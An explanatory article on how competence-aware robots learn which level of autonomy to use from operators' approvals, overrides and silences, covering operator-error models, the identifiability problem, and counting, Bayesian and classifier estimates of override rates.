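# Learning a robot's competence model from human approvals, overrides and interventions

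## How operator responses become a model of competence

A robot that works among people can act alone, ask before acting, act while someone watches, hand the job over, or not act. A competence model is the robot's estimate of which option works best in each situation. The robot can learn this model from how people respond during ordinary work, when they approve an action, reject it, take the controls, or do nothing.

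Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, simulated a robot that delivers packages on a university campus. To reach an office, it has to get through doors that are blue, green or red. The robot can see a door's colour but does not know whether that colour means it may open the door, and the meaning changes from building to building. The operator, who approves, supervises or replaces the robot, knows what the colours mean, so the robot has to work out each building's rule from the operator's responses. A robot that plans with a model learned this way is a competence-aware system (CAS).

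### Levels of autonomy and feedback signals

A level of autonomy is a rule for how the operator takes part in an action, and the campus robot has four levels. With no autonomy, the operator performs the action, in person or by remote control. Under verified autonomy, the robot asks for permission and acts only if the operator approves. Under supervised autonomy, it acts while the operator watches, ready to take over. Under unsupervised autonomy, it acts without needing anyone's attention.

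The robot can receive four feedback signals, depending on its level of autonomy: approval, disapproval, override (the operator takes control while the robot is acting) and silence. Approval and disapproval arise only under verified autonomy, the only level at which the robot asks anyone a question. Overrides arise under supervision. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), the longer journal version of the model, also allows them at the unsupervised level.

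| Level | What happens at the door | Signals in the 2020 version | Signals in the 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The operator opens it | None recorded | Silence |
| Verified | The robot asks, and opens it after a yes | Approval, disapproval | Approval, disapproval |
| Supervised | The robot opens it while the operator watches | Override, silence | Override, silence |
| Unsupervised | The robot opens it alone | None recorded | Override, silence |

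Allowing overrides during unsupervised operation makes sense for a self-driving car, the main example in 2022, because someone may well be sitting in the car and can grab the wheel, even though this level of autonomy does not require them to watch. The authors expect such overrides to be rarer than under supervision, and in one simulation they set the probability to zero. The choice between versions still matters because, in the 2020 version, a robot that has moved to unsupervised operation in some situation stops collecting evidence about that situation.

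All four signals are simple tokens. An approval can be a spoken "yes" or a button press on a touchscreen; in a car, an override can be braking, accelerating or steering. Other researchers have trained robots on numerical scores or full demonstrations of a task. Basich and colleagues chose tokens because a robot can link them to the operator's intention with little ambiguity and the operator can give them with little effort. However, a token doesn't show how strong the operator's reason was, so the robot records both a mild preference and a narrowly avoided accident as "override".

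### What the robot predicts and what it may do

A CAS keeps two tables that are easy to confuse, since both run over situations and levels. (A situation here is a state of the world, as the robot represents it, together with the action it is about to take.)

The feedback profile predicts the operator's response by giving the probability of each signal for each situation and level of autonomy. For opening a green door in the library under verified autonomy, it might give 0.9 for approval and 0.1 for disapproval. It is written λ(s, l, a, l′), the distribution over signals when the robot is in state s, has just acted at level l, and now attempts action a at level l′. The previous level is included because an operator who has been supervising already has a better idea of what the robot is doing, and may be less inclined to override it. The robot never sees the operator's true feedback profile,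 written λᴴ in the papers, so it works with an estimate.

The autonomy profile, κ, lists the levels of autonomy the robot may currently use in each situation, and the planner may choose only from that list. Some entries are permanent. For example, the law might forbid autonomous driving in a school zone, or snow might interfere with the sensors. Other entries start out cautious and can loosen later. The campus robot could initially use only "none" and "verified" at doors and crosswalks, but it could operate unsupervised where there was no obstacle. In a companion simulation, a car that had to pass a parked vehicle also began with "none" and "verified". Once it had pulled into the oncoming lane, the options became "none" and "supervised", because a car there cannot safely stop and wait for an answer.

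Basich and colleagues advise designers to start with a stricter autonomy profile where failure has more serious consequences. If the profile starts too strict, the robot may never reach the best level of autonomy. If it starts with no restrictions, the robot has more options to search through and can act at levels nobody wanted.

A robot can predict with near certainty that its operator would not object to an action and still lack permission to take that action on its own. Most of the learning cycle is about getting from that prediction to permission.

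### One turn of the learning cycle

Suppose the robot reaches a blue door in a building it hardly knows. The planner looks for the route to the goal with the lowest total cost, counting the cost of the action itself, any cost of operating at a given level (such as waiting for a remote operator to become free) and the operator's time and effort. It outputs an action paired with a level, in this case opening the door at the "verified" level.

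The feedback profile affects the robot's plans through those costs. In the 2022 driving simulation, handing the whole manoeuvre to the operator cost 10 units, asking for approval cost 2, and supervision cost 1. A refusal added 3 and an override added 10. If the robot expects an override 5 percent of the time, supervision costs 1.5 on average and asking costs 2.15. At 50 percent, supervision costs 6 and asking costs 3.5, before counting what the robot has to do after a refusal. At 95 percent, supervision costs 10.5, and the robot would do better to hand over from the start. These are only the costs of involving the operator, but they show how a change in predicted responses moves the robot from one level to another. Predicted responses can also change the route. The campus robot sometimes learned to go around a parking lot to avoid crosswalks with poor visibility.

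Back at the door, the operator responds. After a yes, the robot tries the door. After a no, it stays where it is and has to choose again. Had it been working under supervision, silence would have let the action run, while an override would have left the robot wherever the operator took it. (The robot therefore also learns a second estimate, of where operators take it when they take over.)

The robot then stores the response as a label for the state, the action and the level. These records form an ordinary labelled data set, which the robot uses to update its feedback profile. One yes at one blue door is ambiguous evidence, but as records accumulate, the estimate approaches the true profile if the operator's habits stay fixed and every situation keeps coming up. Basich and colleagues point out that the labels require no extra work from the operator, since they all come from help that the robot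 needed anyway.

How much the robot can learn from the records depends on which features of a situation it can distinguish. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that gets approval at closed doors half the time and disapproval the other half. The operator seems erratic until the robot takes the size of the door into account. It then finds that the operator always approves light doors and always refuses heavy ones.

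In the campus simulation, a robot repeating one delivery asked for approval for 45.8 percent of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150, the cycle had eliminated these requests, and the robot did 87.5 percent of its actions unsupervised and left the other 12.5 percent to the operator. The operator was also simulated, and according to the paper, the levels between unsupervised action and operator control should not be expected to empty out in every domain, because the result depends on the cost of help in each.

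### Asking for permission to try a new level

The method described so far gives the robot no way to leave its initial autonomy profile. At doors where it may only ask for approval, it never acts under supervision, so it can't learn how often the operator would override it. It has to explore by trying more autonomy, but this could cause real damage, so the method also includes a gate on exploration.

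Under the gated exploration rule, the robot randomly picks a candidate level from its current level and the ones adjacent to it, favoring levels with lower expected cost. The levels are ordered none, verified, supervised, unsupervised. If the candidate isn't already in the autonomy profile, the robot asks the operator for permission to use it in that situation, and adds it to the profile only if the operator agrees. The robot would do this less often than it updates its predictions.

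Basich and colleagues give the example of a car that is initially allowed to overtake at every level of autonomy except unsupervised. It learns that its driver almost never overrides it in daylight with clear visibility and sparse traffic, so it asks to overtake unsupervised under those conditions, but not at night.

If the profile starts with only levels that the operator would allow, it stays that way, because the gate requires the operator's approval before adding a level. This property is called level-safety, but it guarantees only that the robot stays within what the operator would permit, and an operator can permit something dangerous. The rule as written can add levels but not remove them. In the 2022 experiments, the program made the approval decision instead of a person. It granted the unsupervised level whenever the likelihood of an override was below 0.15 in one driving task and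 below 0.05 in the riskier one.

### Why competence belongs to the robot and the operator together

In ordinary speech, a competent robot is one that does its job well. Much of the technical literature uses the word in roughly that sense. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, for instance, assess a system's decision-making competencies through what they call machine self-confidence. In a CAS, competence is a level of autonomy. It is the level with the lowest expected total cost in a situation, given how the operator really responds:

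χ(s, a) = the level l that minimises q(s, (a, l); λᴴ)

Here q is the expected cost of taking action a at level l and acting optimally afterwards, and λᴴ is the operator's true feedback profile. The robot is level-optimal in a situation when it acts at this level.

Because the formula includes λᴴ, the same robot can have different competences with different operators. Basich and colleagues write that the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be." Suppose a robot opens heavy doors well. One operator knows this and doesn't intervene, but another thinks the robot will break the hinges and takes over every time. With the second operator, the most efficient arrangement is for the operator to open heavy doors from the start, so the robot's competence at opening them is "none", although its motors and software are the same.

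This also means the highest level the operator allows may not be the best one. A nervous operator might agree to supervise and then interrupt so often that it would have taken less effort for the robot to ask first.

The authors define competence this way partly because it spares designers from choosing an arbitrary success rate above which a robot counts as competent. Another reason they give is that operators know things the robot cannot detect, such as black ice on a sidewalk. A robot that learns from overrides can respect that limit without representing ice. *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020) lists legal, ethical and trust-based factors among those that shape the operator's view and may be invisible to the robot. But the operator's mistakes also affect the model, because an override prompted by a groundless dislike of the robot counts the same as one prompted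 by caution about ice.

The formula also ranges over all levels, including ones the operator would never allow. In the driving simulation, unsupervised operation has no operator cost and nobody can override it, so it would seem to have the lowest cost everywhere. To prevent this, the theory assumes that the best level is one the robot can reach with the operator's permission, and the simulations count competence as "none" wherever the operator would refuse or override. The definition is probably best read with that restriction included.

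### Where the approach came from

The idea that a machine should adjust how independently it acts is much older than the CAS. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, which dates from 2002, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) took the central question of adjustable autonomy to be whether and when a machine should transfer a decision to a person. People often decide better, but interrupting them burdens them, and they may not answer. Earlier systems used a single test, such as handing over the decision whenever uncertainty was high or whenever a mistake could do serious harm.

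Scerri and his co-authors tested their method in their own research group. For more than six months, software assistants rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found presenters, and decided thousands of times whether to act or to consult their users. Some users wanted a guarantee that certain decisions would always come to them, so the researchers added constraints that let users forbid or require particular actions. The autonomy profile serves a similar purpose in a CAS.

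Another line of work dealt with robots that ask for help. The CoBots, office robots that Manuela Veloso and her colleagues built, have no arms, so they ask people to put things in their baskets. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) describes a method, first published in 2009, that lets a learner decide when to ask. In a driving simulation, the learner acted alone if its situation resembled earlier examples closely enough and its classifier was confident enough about the right action. Otherwise it paused and asked its teacher for a demonstration. The teacher could also step in after a mistake and show the correct action. The learner asked less as it gathered more examples.

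That is close to a CAS, but the teacher's responses there train the robot in what to do. A CAS starts with a model of its task and uses the operator's responses to predict future ones. The 2020 paper presented this prediction, together with the use of several kinds of feedback, as its contribution to adjustable autonomy. The planner in a CAS also sets the level of autonomy in advance, whereas *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* notes that in many other systems the supervisor can start a change of level, and in some the robot can too. The 2022 paper kept the basic design and added a way for the robot to notice when its representation of the world lacks something the operator is reacting to. Both papers assume a single operator whose pattern of responses stays fixed.

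## What an approval, an override or a silence reveals

An operator's response to a robot's action, including silence, is a noisy label. It is evidence, sometimes wrong, about whether the robot's level of autonomy was acceptable for that action. Suppose the campus robot starts to open a heavy door under supervision and the operator takes over. The robot may have been about to damage the hinges, or the operator may have misjudged a push that would have worked. If the operator does nothing, the robot may be doing well, or the operator may be reading a message instead of watching.

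"Acceptable" here means meeting the operator's own standard, which can include more than safety. In one example from Basich and colleagues, a car is waiting safely behind a parked truck, but its driver takes over because other cars are queuing behind them.

### A simple model of operator error

Three numbers are enough for a first model. Let q be the share of attempts that are unacceptable, m the chance that the operator misses an unacceptable attempt, and a the chance that the operator overrides an acceptable one. Overrides then come from two sources, the bad attempts that the operator catches and the good ones that the operator interrupts:

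override rate = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)a

Consider an example of 100 attempts with q = 0.3, m = 0.3 and a = 0.1. The operator catches 21 of the 30 unacceptable attempts and misses 9. Of the 70 acceptable attempts, the operator interrupts 7 and lets 63 run. That makes 28 overrides, 21 of them justified, so an override raises the probability that the attempt was unacceptable from 0.30 to 0.75. The operator stays silent on the other 72 attempts, 9 of them unacceptable, so silence lowers the probability to 0.125.

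Basich and colleagues instead describe operators with a single number. They assume that each situation has one correct response, and call an operator ε-consistent if the operator gives it with probability at least ε in every situation. The operator above responds correctly to 70 percent of unacceptable attempts and 90 percent of acceptable ones, so ε can be at most 0.7. An operator with the two error rates swapped (m = 0.1, a = 0.3) has the same limit but overrides 48 of 100 attempts, and each override raises the probability of "unacceptable" only to 0.56. To interpret an override, the robot therefore needs information about which kind of mistake the operator tends to make.

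The formula also applies the same m and a to every attempt. According to *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), this is the standard assumption in research on noisy labels, and it has worked in practice even where error rates varied from case to case. It seems less reliable for a supervised robot. Fog, for example, can make the robot drive worse and also stop the operator from noticing its mistakes, in which case m is highest where mistakes are most common.

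### Different causes, same override rate

The robot doesn't observe q, m or a. It observes 28 overrides in 100 attempts, and several very different arrangements produce that number.

| Robot and operator | q | m | a | Override rate | Unacceptable, given an override | Unacceptable, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker robot, operator who misses things | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
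| Better robot, operator who misses nothing | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Faultless robot, nervous operator | 0 | any | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

More data of the same kind won't help, because after 10,000 attempts the robot would know the override rate very precisely but still have one equation with three unknowns. Methods that learn from noisy labels generally face this problem. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) explains that a learner with only noisy labels has to identify how the errors arise before it can reliably recover the true labels. Where error rates vary from case to case, existing methods do this by adding something beyond the labels, such as an assumed upper limit on the error rates or outside information about them.

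### Information that would separate them

If the robot already knows the operator's error rates, it can solve the equation for q:

q = (override rate − a) / (1 − m − a)

With an override rate of 0.28 and a = 0.1, this gives q = 0.3 if m is 0.3, and q = 0.2 if m is 0. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) extends this to any number of labels by inverting a matrix of error rates. The correction becomes unstable for poor operators. With m = 0.5 and a = 0.4, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point error in the override percentage becomes a ten-point error in q. If m + a = 1, the operator overrides good and bad attempts equally often, so the responses don't indicate which attempts were good.

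The error rates could come from an audit in which someone carefully reviews a sample of the robot's recordings. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (2021) describes a method that estimates such rates from a small set of correctly labelled cases. Auditing silences would quickly distinguish the first two rows of the table, because one in eight silences would follow an unacceptable attempt in the first row and none would in the second. Auditing overrides would barely distinguish them, because 75 percent of overrides would be justified in one row and 71 percent in the other.

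Repeated visits can also help distinguish the first two rows of the table. Suppose the robot visits each door many times, and supervision is either acceptable or unacceptable at a given door. In the first row, 30 percent of doors would draw overrides on 70 percent of visits, and the rest on 10 percent. In the second row, 20 percent of doors would draw an override on every visit, and the rest on 10 percent of visits. The overall override rate is 28 percent in both rows, but the overrides are distributed differently across doors.

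The robot needs at least three visits to each door. With two, it can also count how often the operator overrides both times, which is 15.4 percent of doors in the first row. But a robot with q = 0.2 and an operator with m ≈ 0.17 and a ≈ 0.14 would produce the same 28 percent and the same 15.4 percent. A third visit distinguishes the two cases, because the operator overrides all three times at 10.4 percent of doors in the first row and 11.7 percent in the alternative. *InstanT* (2023) restates a general proof by Liu and colleagues that the error rates can be identified from three independent noisy labels of the same case, but not from two. The robot also has to assume that the operator overrides bad attempts more often than good ones, or it could swap the two groups.

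It is hard to get independent judgments from one operator, because someone who wrongly believes that the robot can't open heavy doors will make the same mistake on every visit. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves, for data with several labels per case, that three noisy labels aren't enough if they are still dependent given the true label. Having three people review the same recording would therefore help only if they didn't all tend to make the same mistakes.

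### Approving a plan, interrupting an action, doing nothing

Operators judge different things when they approve and when they override, but the model so far has treated every response as the same kind of label with different error rates. An operator who approves is judging a plan, usually assuming that the robot will carry it out as expected, while one who overrides is reacting to how the action is going. A driver might approve a left turn and then grab the wheel halfway through, and both responses could be correct. The robot's estimates of m and a from approvals therefore may not apply to overrides.

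Silence is harder to interpret because it has no event attached to it. Under supervision, it may mean assent, but the operator may also have looked away, or seen a small problem and not thought it worth taking over. Suppose the first operator in the table watches only half the time. Their chance of missing an unacceptable attempt rises from 0.3 to 0.65, and their chance of interrupting an acceptable one falls to 0.05. Silence then lowers the probability of "unacceptable" only from 0.30 to about 0.23. If nobody is watching, as may be the case at the unsupervised level, the probability stays at 0.30. A competence-aware system stores the level with each response, so it can at least distinguish silence under supervision from silence at the unsupervised level.

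An earlier project treated human responses as noisy labels in much the same way. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) considered a car trained in a simulator that had no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car can't tell a street with an ambulance from one without, so it receives both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels for what looks like a single situation. They called a situation a blind spot if the car's action was unacceptable in even one of the real states that the car perceives as that situation. One direct "unacceptable" label is therefore enough to establish a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can prove that the situation is safe.

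That rule worked in the experiments because the supervisor was a program that never objected to an acceptable action. If a person interrupted 10 percent of acceptable attempts, the robot would have an 88 percent chance of at least one needless override in 20 visits to a safe door, and after that override it would avoid the door permanently.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also looked at a weaker signal, in which the robot watches a person do the task and notes where the person's action differs from its own. A difference doesn't prove the robot was wrong, since both actions may be fine. Likewise, if an operator takes over and steers left where the robot would have gone straight, that alone doesn't show that going straight was unacceptable.

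### What the robot never sees after an override

An override stops the robot from finding out what would have happened. If a driver takes over from a self-driving car as it tries to pass a truck, the car can record where the driver steered, but not whether it would have got past the truck by itself. When a person refuses to approve an action, the robot doesn't find out how that action would have turned out either.

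This makes an operator's missed problems easier to detect than needless overrides. A missed problem may leave a scratched door or a recording of a near miss, which an auditor can find. After a needless override, nothing shows what would have happened without it, so the auditor has to guess or rerun the situation in a simulator.

The missing outcomes also make the robot's record look better than it should. In the first worked example, the robot completes 72 attempts, and 63 of them (87.5 percent) are acceptable. Without the operator, only 70 percent of its attempts would be acceptable. If the robot used its completed attempts to decide whether it still needed supervision, it would count the effect of the operator's interventions as its own competence.

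### Which moment the operator objected to

A competence-aware system stores an override as a label on the action it was performing at the time, but the mistake may have come earlier. If a driver takes over when the car is already in the oncoming lane, the driver may be objecting to the decision to pull out several seconds before. Planning reduces this problem because the system judges each action by its expected consequences over the rest of the route, so an override it expects in the oncoming lane also counts against pulling out. The label is still attached to the wrong action, though. Basich and colleagues leave uncertainty about timing, and feedback about past or future actions, to future work.

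Researchers who use interventions to train robots have tried applying the label to states before the takeover and to states after it. RLIF (Luo and colleagues) penalises the states just before a takeover. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses predicted future states. Its system shows the operator where the robot is heading, and the operator takes over if the predicted path ends badly. The system then assumes that the operator would prefer the same correction in each of the next L predicted states. If L is too small, the robot learns little about the dangerous states ahead, but if L is too large, the system applies the correction to states where the operator would have done something else. The paper's theoretical bound on the robot's performance contains an error term for each problem.

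*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) rewards a robot for the actions people take during an intervention. In a toy example on a 20-by-20 grid, a simple version of the method let this reward spread backwards and wrongly credit the states before the takeover, where the robot had been failing. The robot came to value those states and got stuck. The researchers fixed this by keeping a separate value estimate that excluded the reward for interventions.

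### Models of when people intervene

In the simple model, m and a are fixed numbers with no explanation behind them. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, tried to explain where interventions come from. Their operator compares the action they would take themselves with what they expect the robot to do, and takes over if the improvement is worth the effort:

P(intervene) = Φ(value of the operator's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

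Here c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, and the operator thinks that taking over would improve the outcome by 3 units. If c is 2, the operator intervenes with probability Φ(3 − 2), or 0.84. If the jar is plastic and the improvement is only 1 unit, the probability is 0.16. If the controls are awkward and c rises to 4, the probability for the glass jar also falls to 0.16.

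In this model, the operator has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so "expected value" depends on the operator's mental model of the robot. An operator may therefore override needlessly because they still expect a collision after the robot has learned to steer around jars. Misses also become less likely as the stakes rise, so neither error rate is constant.

The model also lets a robot learn from silence. Korkmaz and Bıyık train one neural network to represent the robot's policy and another to represent the operator's mental model. Half of the training objective trains both networks to predict whether the operator will intervene at each moment, including moments when the operator does nothing. The other half trains the policy to match the operator's corrections. The formula treats silence as evidence that the robot's expected action was good enough, given the effort of taking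 over, and has no term for whether the operator is looking.

It doesn't remove the identification problem either, because interventions could become rarer if the robot improved, if the operator came to trust it more, or if taking over became harder. The researchers deal with the last possibility by setting c by hand for each task. Their simulated operators intervened according to the same formula, so the simulations show that the method can learn from people who behave this way, but not whether people do. A study with ten participants tested that more directly, and the model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did. They acknowledge that their model considers only the current state and assumes that the operator has an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

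Teegavarapu and colleagues dispute the focus on a single moment. They argue that people step in when a robot has stopped making progress for a while, and their model has two intervention probabilities:

P(intervene) = α if the robot's progress over the last k steps is below δ, and β otherwise

If "unacceptable" means "stalled", then α is 1 − m and β is a, so this is the simple model with "unacceptable" defined over a stretch of time. On held-out human data, this version found 61 percent of intervention moments, against 45 percent for a model based on the quality of the current action. But only 17.5 percent of the moments it flagged were real interventions, so the exact timing remains hard to predict. It also needs a good measure of progress, which came from a separately trained expert policy in simulation.

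### When predicting the response is enough

Basich and colleagues' reply to much of this is that a robot choosing a level of autonomy has to recognise the limits on its autonomy but doesn't have to know the reasons for them, such as the black ice it can't detect.

The arithmetic supports them up to a point. With the costs from their driving simulation, where supervision costs 1 and an override adds 10, an override rate of 0.28 gives an expected cost of 3.8. This expected cost is the same for all three rows of the earlier table, and it is lower than the cost of 10 for handing over. A robot that predicts the override rate correctly will make the same choice whether it has a mechanical problem or a nervous operator.

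The reply depends on another of their assumptions, that the operator understands the robot well enough to stop any action it can't complete. If the operator misses some of these actions, the override rate doesn't include the cost of the resulting failures. In the first row of the table, 9 attempts in 100 are unacceptable and go ahead anyway. If each of these cost 50 units and the robot's model of the task left this out, the real cost of supervision would be 8.3 units per attempt instead of 3.8. In the second row it would still be 3.8.

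The cause matters most when the robot is about to move to a level where nobody will override it. Suppose it may do so once the likelihood of an override falls below 0.15. A robot that makes unacceptable attempts 10 percent of the time, with an operator who catches all of them, has an override rate of 0.10 and would pass. A robot that makes them 25 percent of the time, with an operator who misses 60 percent of them, has the same override rate and would also pass. Once supervision ends, the first robot will make 10 unacceptable attempts in every 100, and the second will make 25.

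## Counting, Bayesian and classifier-based estimates compared

The calculations so far took the override rate as known, but a robot has to estimate it, often from a handful of attempts. It can count overrides, combine the count with a prior assumption (a Bayesian estimate), or train a classifier, which is a program that predicts the operator's response from features of the situation. Suppose the campus robot has opened green doors under supervision in three buildings, with these invented results:

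| Building | Attempts | Overrides | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |

The operator seems to accept the robot opening green doors in B and to object in C. The robot has hardly been to A.

### Counting

The counting estimate for a situation is the number of overrides k divided by the number of attempts n. It needs no assumption about how one situation resembles another, and with enough attempts it gets close to the true override rate, as long as the operator's habits stay fixed.

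The counting estimate can be badly wrong when there are few attempts. The estimated override rate for A is 0 because the operator let all three attempts run, but an operator who overrides 30 percent of attempts would still let three in a row run 34 percent of the time.

Overestimating the override rate is harder to undo. Suppose the robot's first attempt in a new building ends in an override. The estimated override rate is then 1, and under the driving simulation's cost values, supervision would cost 11 units and handing over would cost 10. The robot hands over from then on and gets no more evidence about supervision in that building. If the true override rate were 0.05, this would happen in an average of one in twenty new buildings.

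Hoeffding's bound gives the number of attempts that is always enough. If p is the true rate and p̂ is the counting estimate after n independent attempts, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

An error of less than 0.1 with 95 percent confidence requires n to be at least ln(40)/0.02, or 185 attempts. Halving the permitted error raises this to 738. These numbers apply to each situation separately, so a robot that distinguishes 100 situations would need 18,500 attempts for an error of less than 0.1 in each. To be 95 percent confident that all 100 estimates are within 0.1 of the true values, it would need 41,500.

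The bound holds for any true rate, which makes it pessimistic when overrides are very rare or very common. Ruling out a high rate takes fewer attempts. If an operator's true override rate were 0.15 or more, the chance of 19 attempts in a row without an override would be less than 5 percent. For a rate of 0.05 or more, the number is 59. Basich and colleagues used those two rates in 2022 as thresholds for granting unsupervised operation. Building A's estimate of 0 is below both thresholds, but it is based on only 3 silent attempts.

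*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes a variant of counting for a task that the robot repeats many times. For each time step of the task, the system keeps a running average of whether the operator took over, giving less weight to older responses. Its designers conclude that if this estimate falls below a lower limit, the system should not rely on the operator to step in and might alert them. In a CAS, the same low estimate would be a reason to reduce supervision.

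### Adding a prior

A Bayesian estimate starts with a probability distribution over possible override rates and updates it after each response. When there are two possible signals, the usual choice is a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, which work like imaginary overrides and imaginary silences that the robot counts before it has any data. After k overrides in n attempts, the average of the updated distribution is

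(α + k) / (α + β + n)

Setting α and β to 1 makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. The estimates are then 1/5 = 0.20 for A, 3/42 = 0.071 for B and 10/12 = 0.833 for C. An override on the first attempt in a new building would give an estimate of 2/3, and supervision would cost 7.7 units. Handing over would still cost more, so the robot would try again.

The distribution also shows how uncertain each estimate is. For A, the chance that the true rate is above 0.2 is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. For B, it is 0.7 percent, even though the operator has overridden the robot twice in B and never in A.

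The prior affects the estimate most where there is the least data. The table below compares three priors, including one from a designer who expects few overrides (1 imaginary override and 9 silences) and one from a designer who expects the operator to override half the time (5 of each).

| Imaginary overrides and silences | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (counting) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.833 |
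| 1 and 9 | 0.077 | 0.060 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.385 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

The estimate for A is five times as high under the last prior as under the one before it. Ten imaginary attempts can also outweigh strong evidence. Under the optimistic prior, the estimate for C is only 0.50, although the operator overrode nine of ten attempts. A designer could base the prior on data from similar buildings or other operators instead of guessing.

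If there are more than two possible signals, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta distribution, with one parameter per signal. The estimate for signal i is (αᵢ + nᵢ) / (sum of all α + n). A CAS with the four signals described earlier doesn't strictly need a Dirichlet distribution, because only two of the signals are possible at any one level. It would need one if the robot distinguished between kinds of override, such as the operator stopping its arm and opening the door by hand.

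A Dirichlet prior that seems neutral can favor overrides. With one imaginary response for each of the two kinds of override and one for silence, the robot assumes a two-thirds chance of an override before it has any data. The estimate for A then rises from 0.20 to 0.33 only because the designer split the override category in two. Giving each kind of override half an imaginary response avoids this.

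### Deciding where to gather more evidence

The robot can use this uncertainty to choose where to try next. Suppose it is allowed to work unsupervised in a building once its estimated override rate there is below 0.15. With the uniform prior, B qualifies and A doesn't. Two more silent attempts in A would lower its estimate to 0.143, which has a two-thirds chance of happening under the current distribution. In B, it would take four overrides in a row to change the decision. The next few supervised attempts are therefore more useful in A.

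However, after those two silent attempts there would still be a 38 percent chance that the true rate in A was above 0.15. A more careful rule would require a 95 percent chance that the rate is below the threshold. B would just pass, at 95.7 percent, and A would need 18 silent attempts in total. The uncertainty about A makes it worth exploring but unsafe to leave unsupervised, so it is better to explore it under supervision.

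In their 2022 experiments, Basich and colleagues did not use this kind of uncertainty when choosing which level of autonomy to explore. They started with a rule that picks each level with a probability proportional to e^(−expected cost). Under that rule, a level that costs 10 units more than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked. To make exploration more efficient, they gave each level a score that rises, up to a maximum of 1, each time the robot picks a different level, and resets to 0 when the robot picks that level. The probability of picking a level is proportional to e^score, so no neighbouring level can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another. The robot therefore returns regularly to neglected levels, regardless of how many responses it already has there.

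### Borrowing evidence from similar doors

In both methods so far, each building is a separate problem, and the 40 attempts in B have no effect on the estimate for A. One way to connect them is to let a situation borrow counts from similar ones. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes do this in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023), with a method called a continuous correlated beta process. They used it to predict whether a robot's controller would succeed, but it works the same way for overrides. Each response in situation s′ adds K(s′, s) to the counts for situation s, where K measures how similar the two situations are:

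overrides = α + Σ K(s′, s) over all overridden attempts

silences = β + Σ K(s′, s) over all silent attempts

Suppose attempts in B count half as much as attempts in A when estimating A's rate, and attempts in C count a tenth as much. With the uniform prior, A then has 2.9 overrides and 23.1 silences, and the estimate is 0.11. If the weights for B and C were swapped, the estimate would be 0.41. The method gives a usable estimate after three attempts, but that estimate depends heavily on the designer's idea of which buildings are alike.

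*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes the same process and uses both the average and the standard deviation of the resulting distribution. One of its controllers learns from human demonstrations. After many recent demonstrations, the method raises the uncertainty about that controller, presumably because the earlier outcomes came from a less trained version. A similar adjustment would make sense for a competence model after a software update.

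### Classifiers

A classifier learns from the data which features matter. Logistic regression, the simplest common type, adds up the features with a weight for each and turns the sum into a probability:

P(override) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

If the only feature is colour, all 53 attempts look the same, since every door was green. The model can do no better than predict the overall rate of 11/53, or 0.21, at every green door. This is four times too high for B and far too low for C.

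With the building as a feature, the model can fit each building separately. It then reproduces the counting estimates, including their problem with A, where a probability of exactly 0 would require an infinite weight. The usual solution is to penalise large weights, which has much the same effect as a prior. The building's name also doesn't help in a building that the robot has never visited.

A feature that different buildings share is more useful. Suppose the doors in A and B are light and those in C are heavy. The model would estimate 2/43, or 0.047, for light doors and 0.90 for heavy ones. That gives it a well-supported estimate for A and a prediction for green doors anywhere on campus. But these 53 attempts can't show that weight is the reason for the overrides. If the operator objected because people were working behind the doors in C, the robot would be wrong about heavy doors elsewhere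 and about light doors with people behind them.

Simple logistic regression also assumes that each feature has the same effect regardless of the others. On the campus, the meaning of a colour changes between buildings. Suppose the operator accepts green and refuses red in one building, and does the opposite in another. With equal numbers of attempts, a model with one weight for colour and one for building would predict a 0.5 probability of acceptance for all four combinations. The model needs an extra term for the combination of colour and building.

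Tree ensembles find such combinations without anyone specifying them in advance. A decision tree splits the data, for example by building and then by colour, and predicts the share of overrides in each final group. Small changes in the data can change a single tree a lot, so a random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. The spread of those predictions gives a rough idea of the uncertainty, but it is unreliable because in a region with no data, all the trees may extend the same nearby group and give similar predictions.

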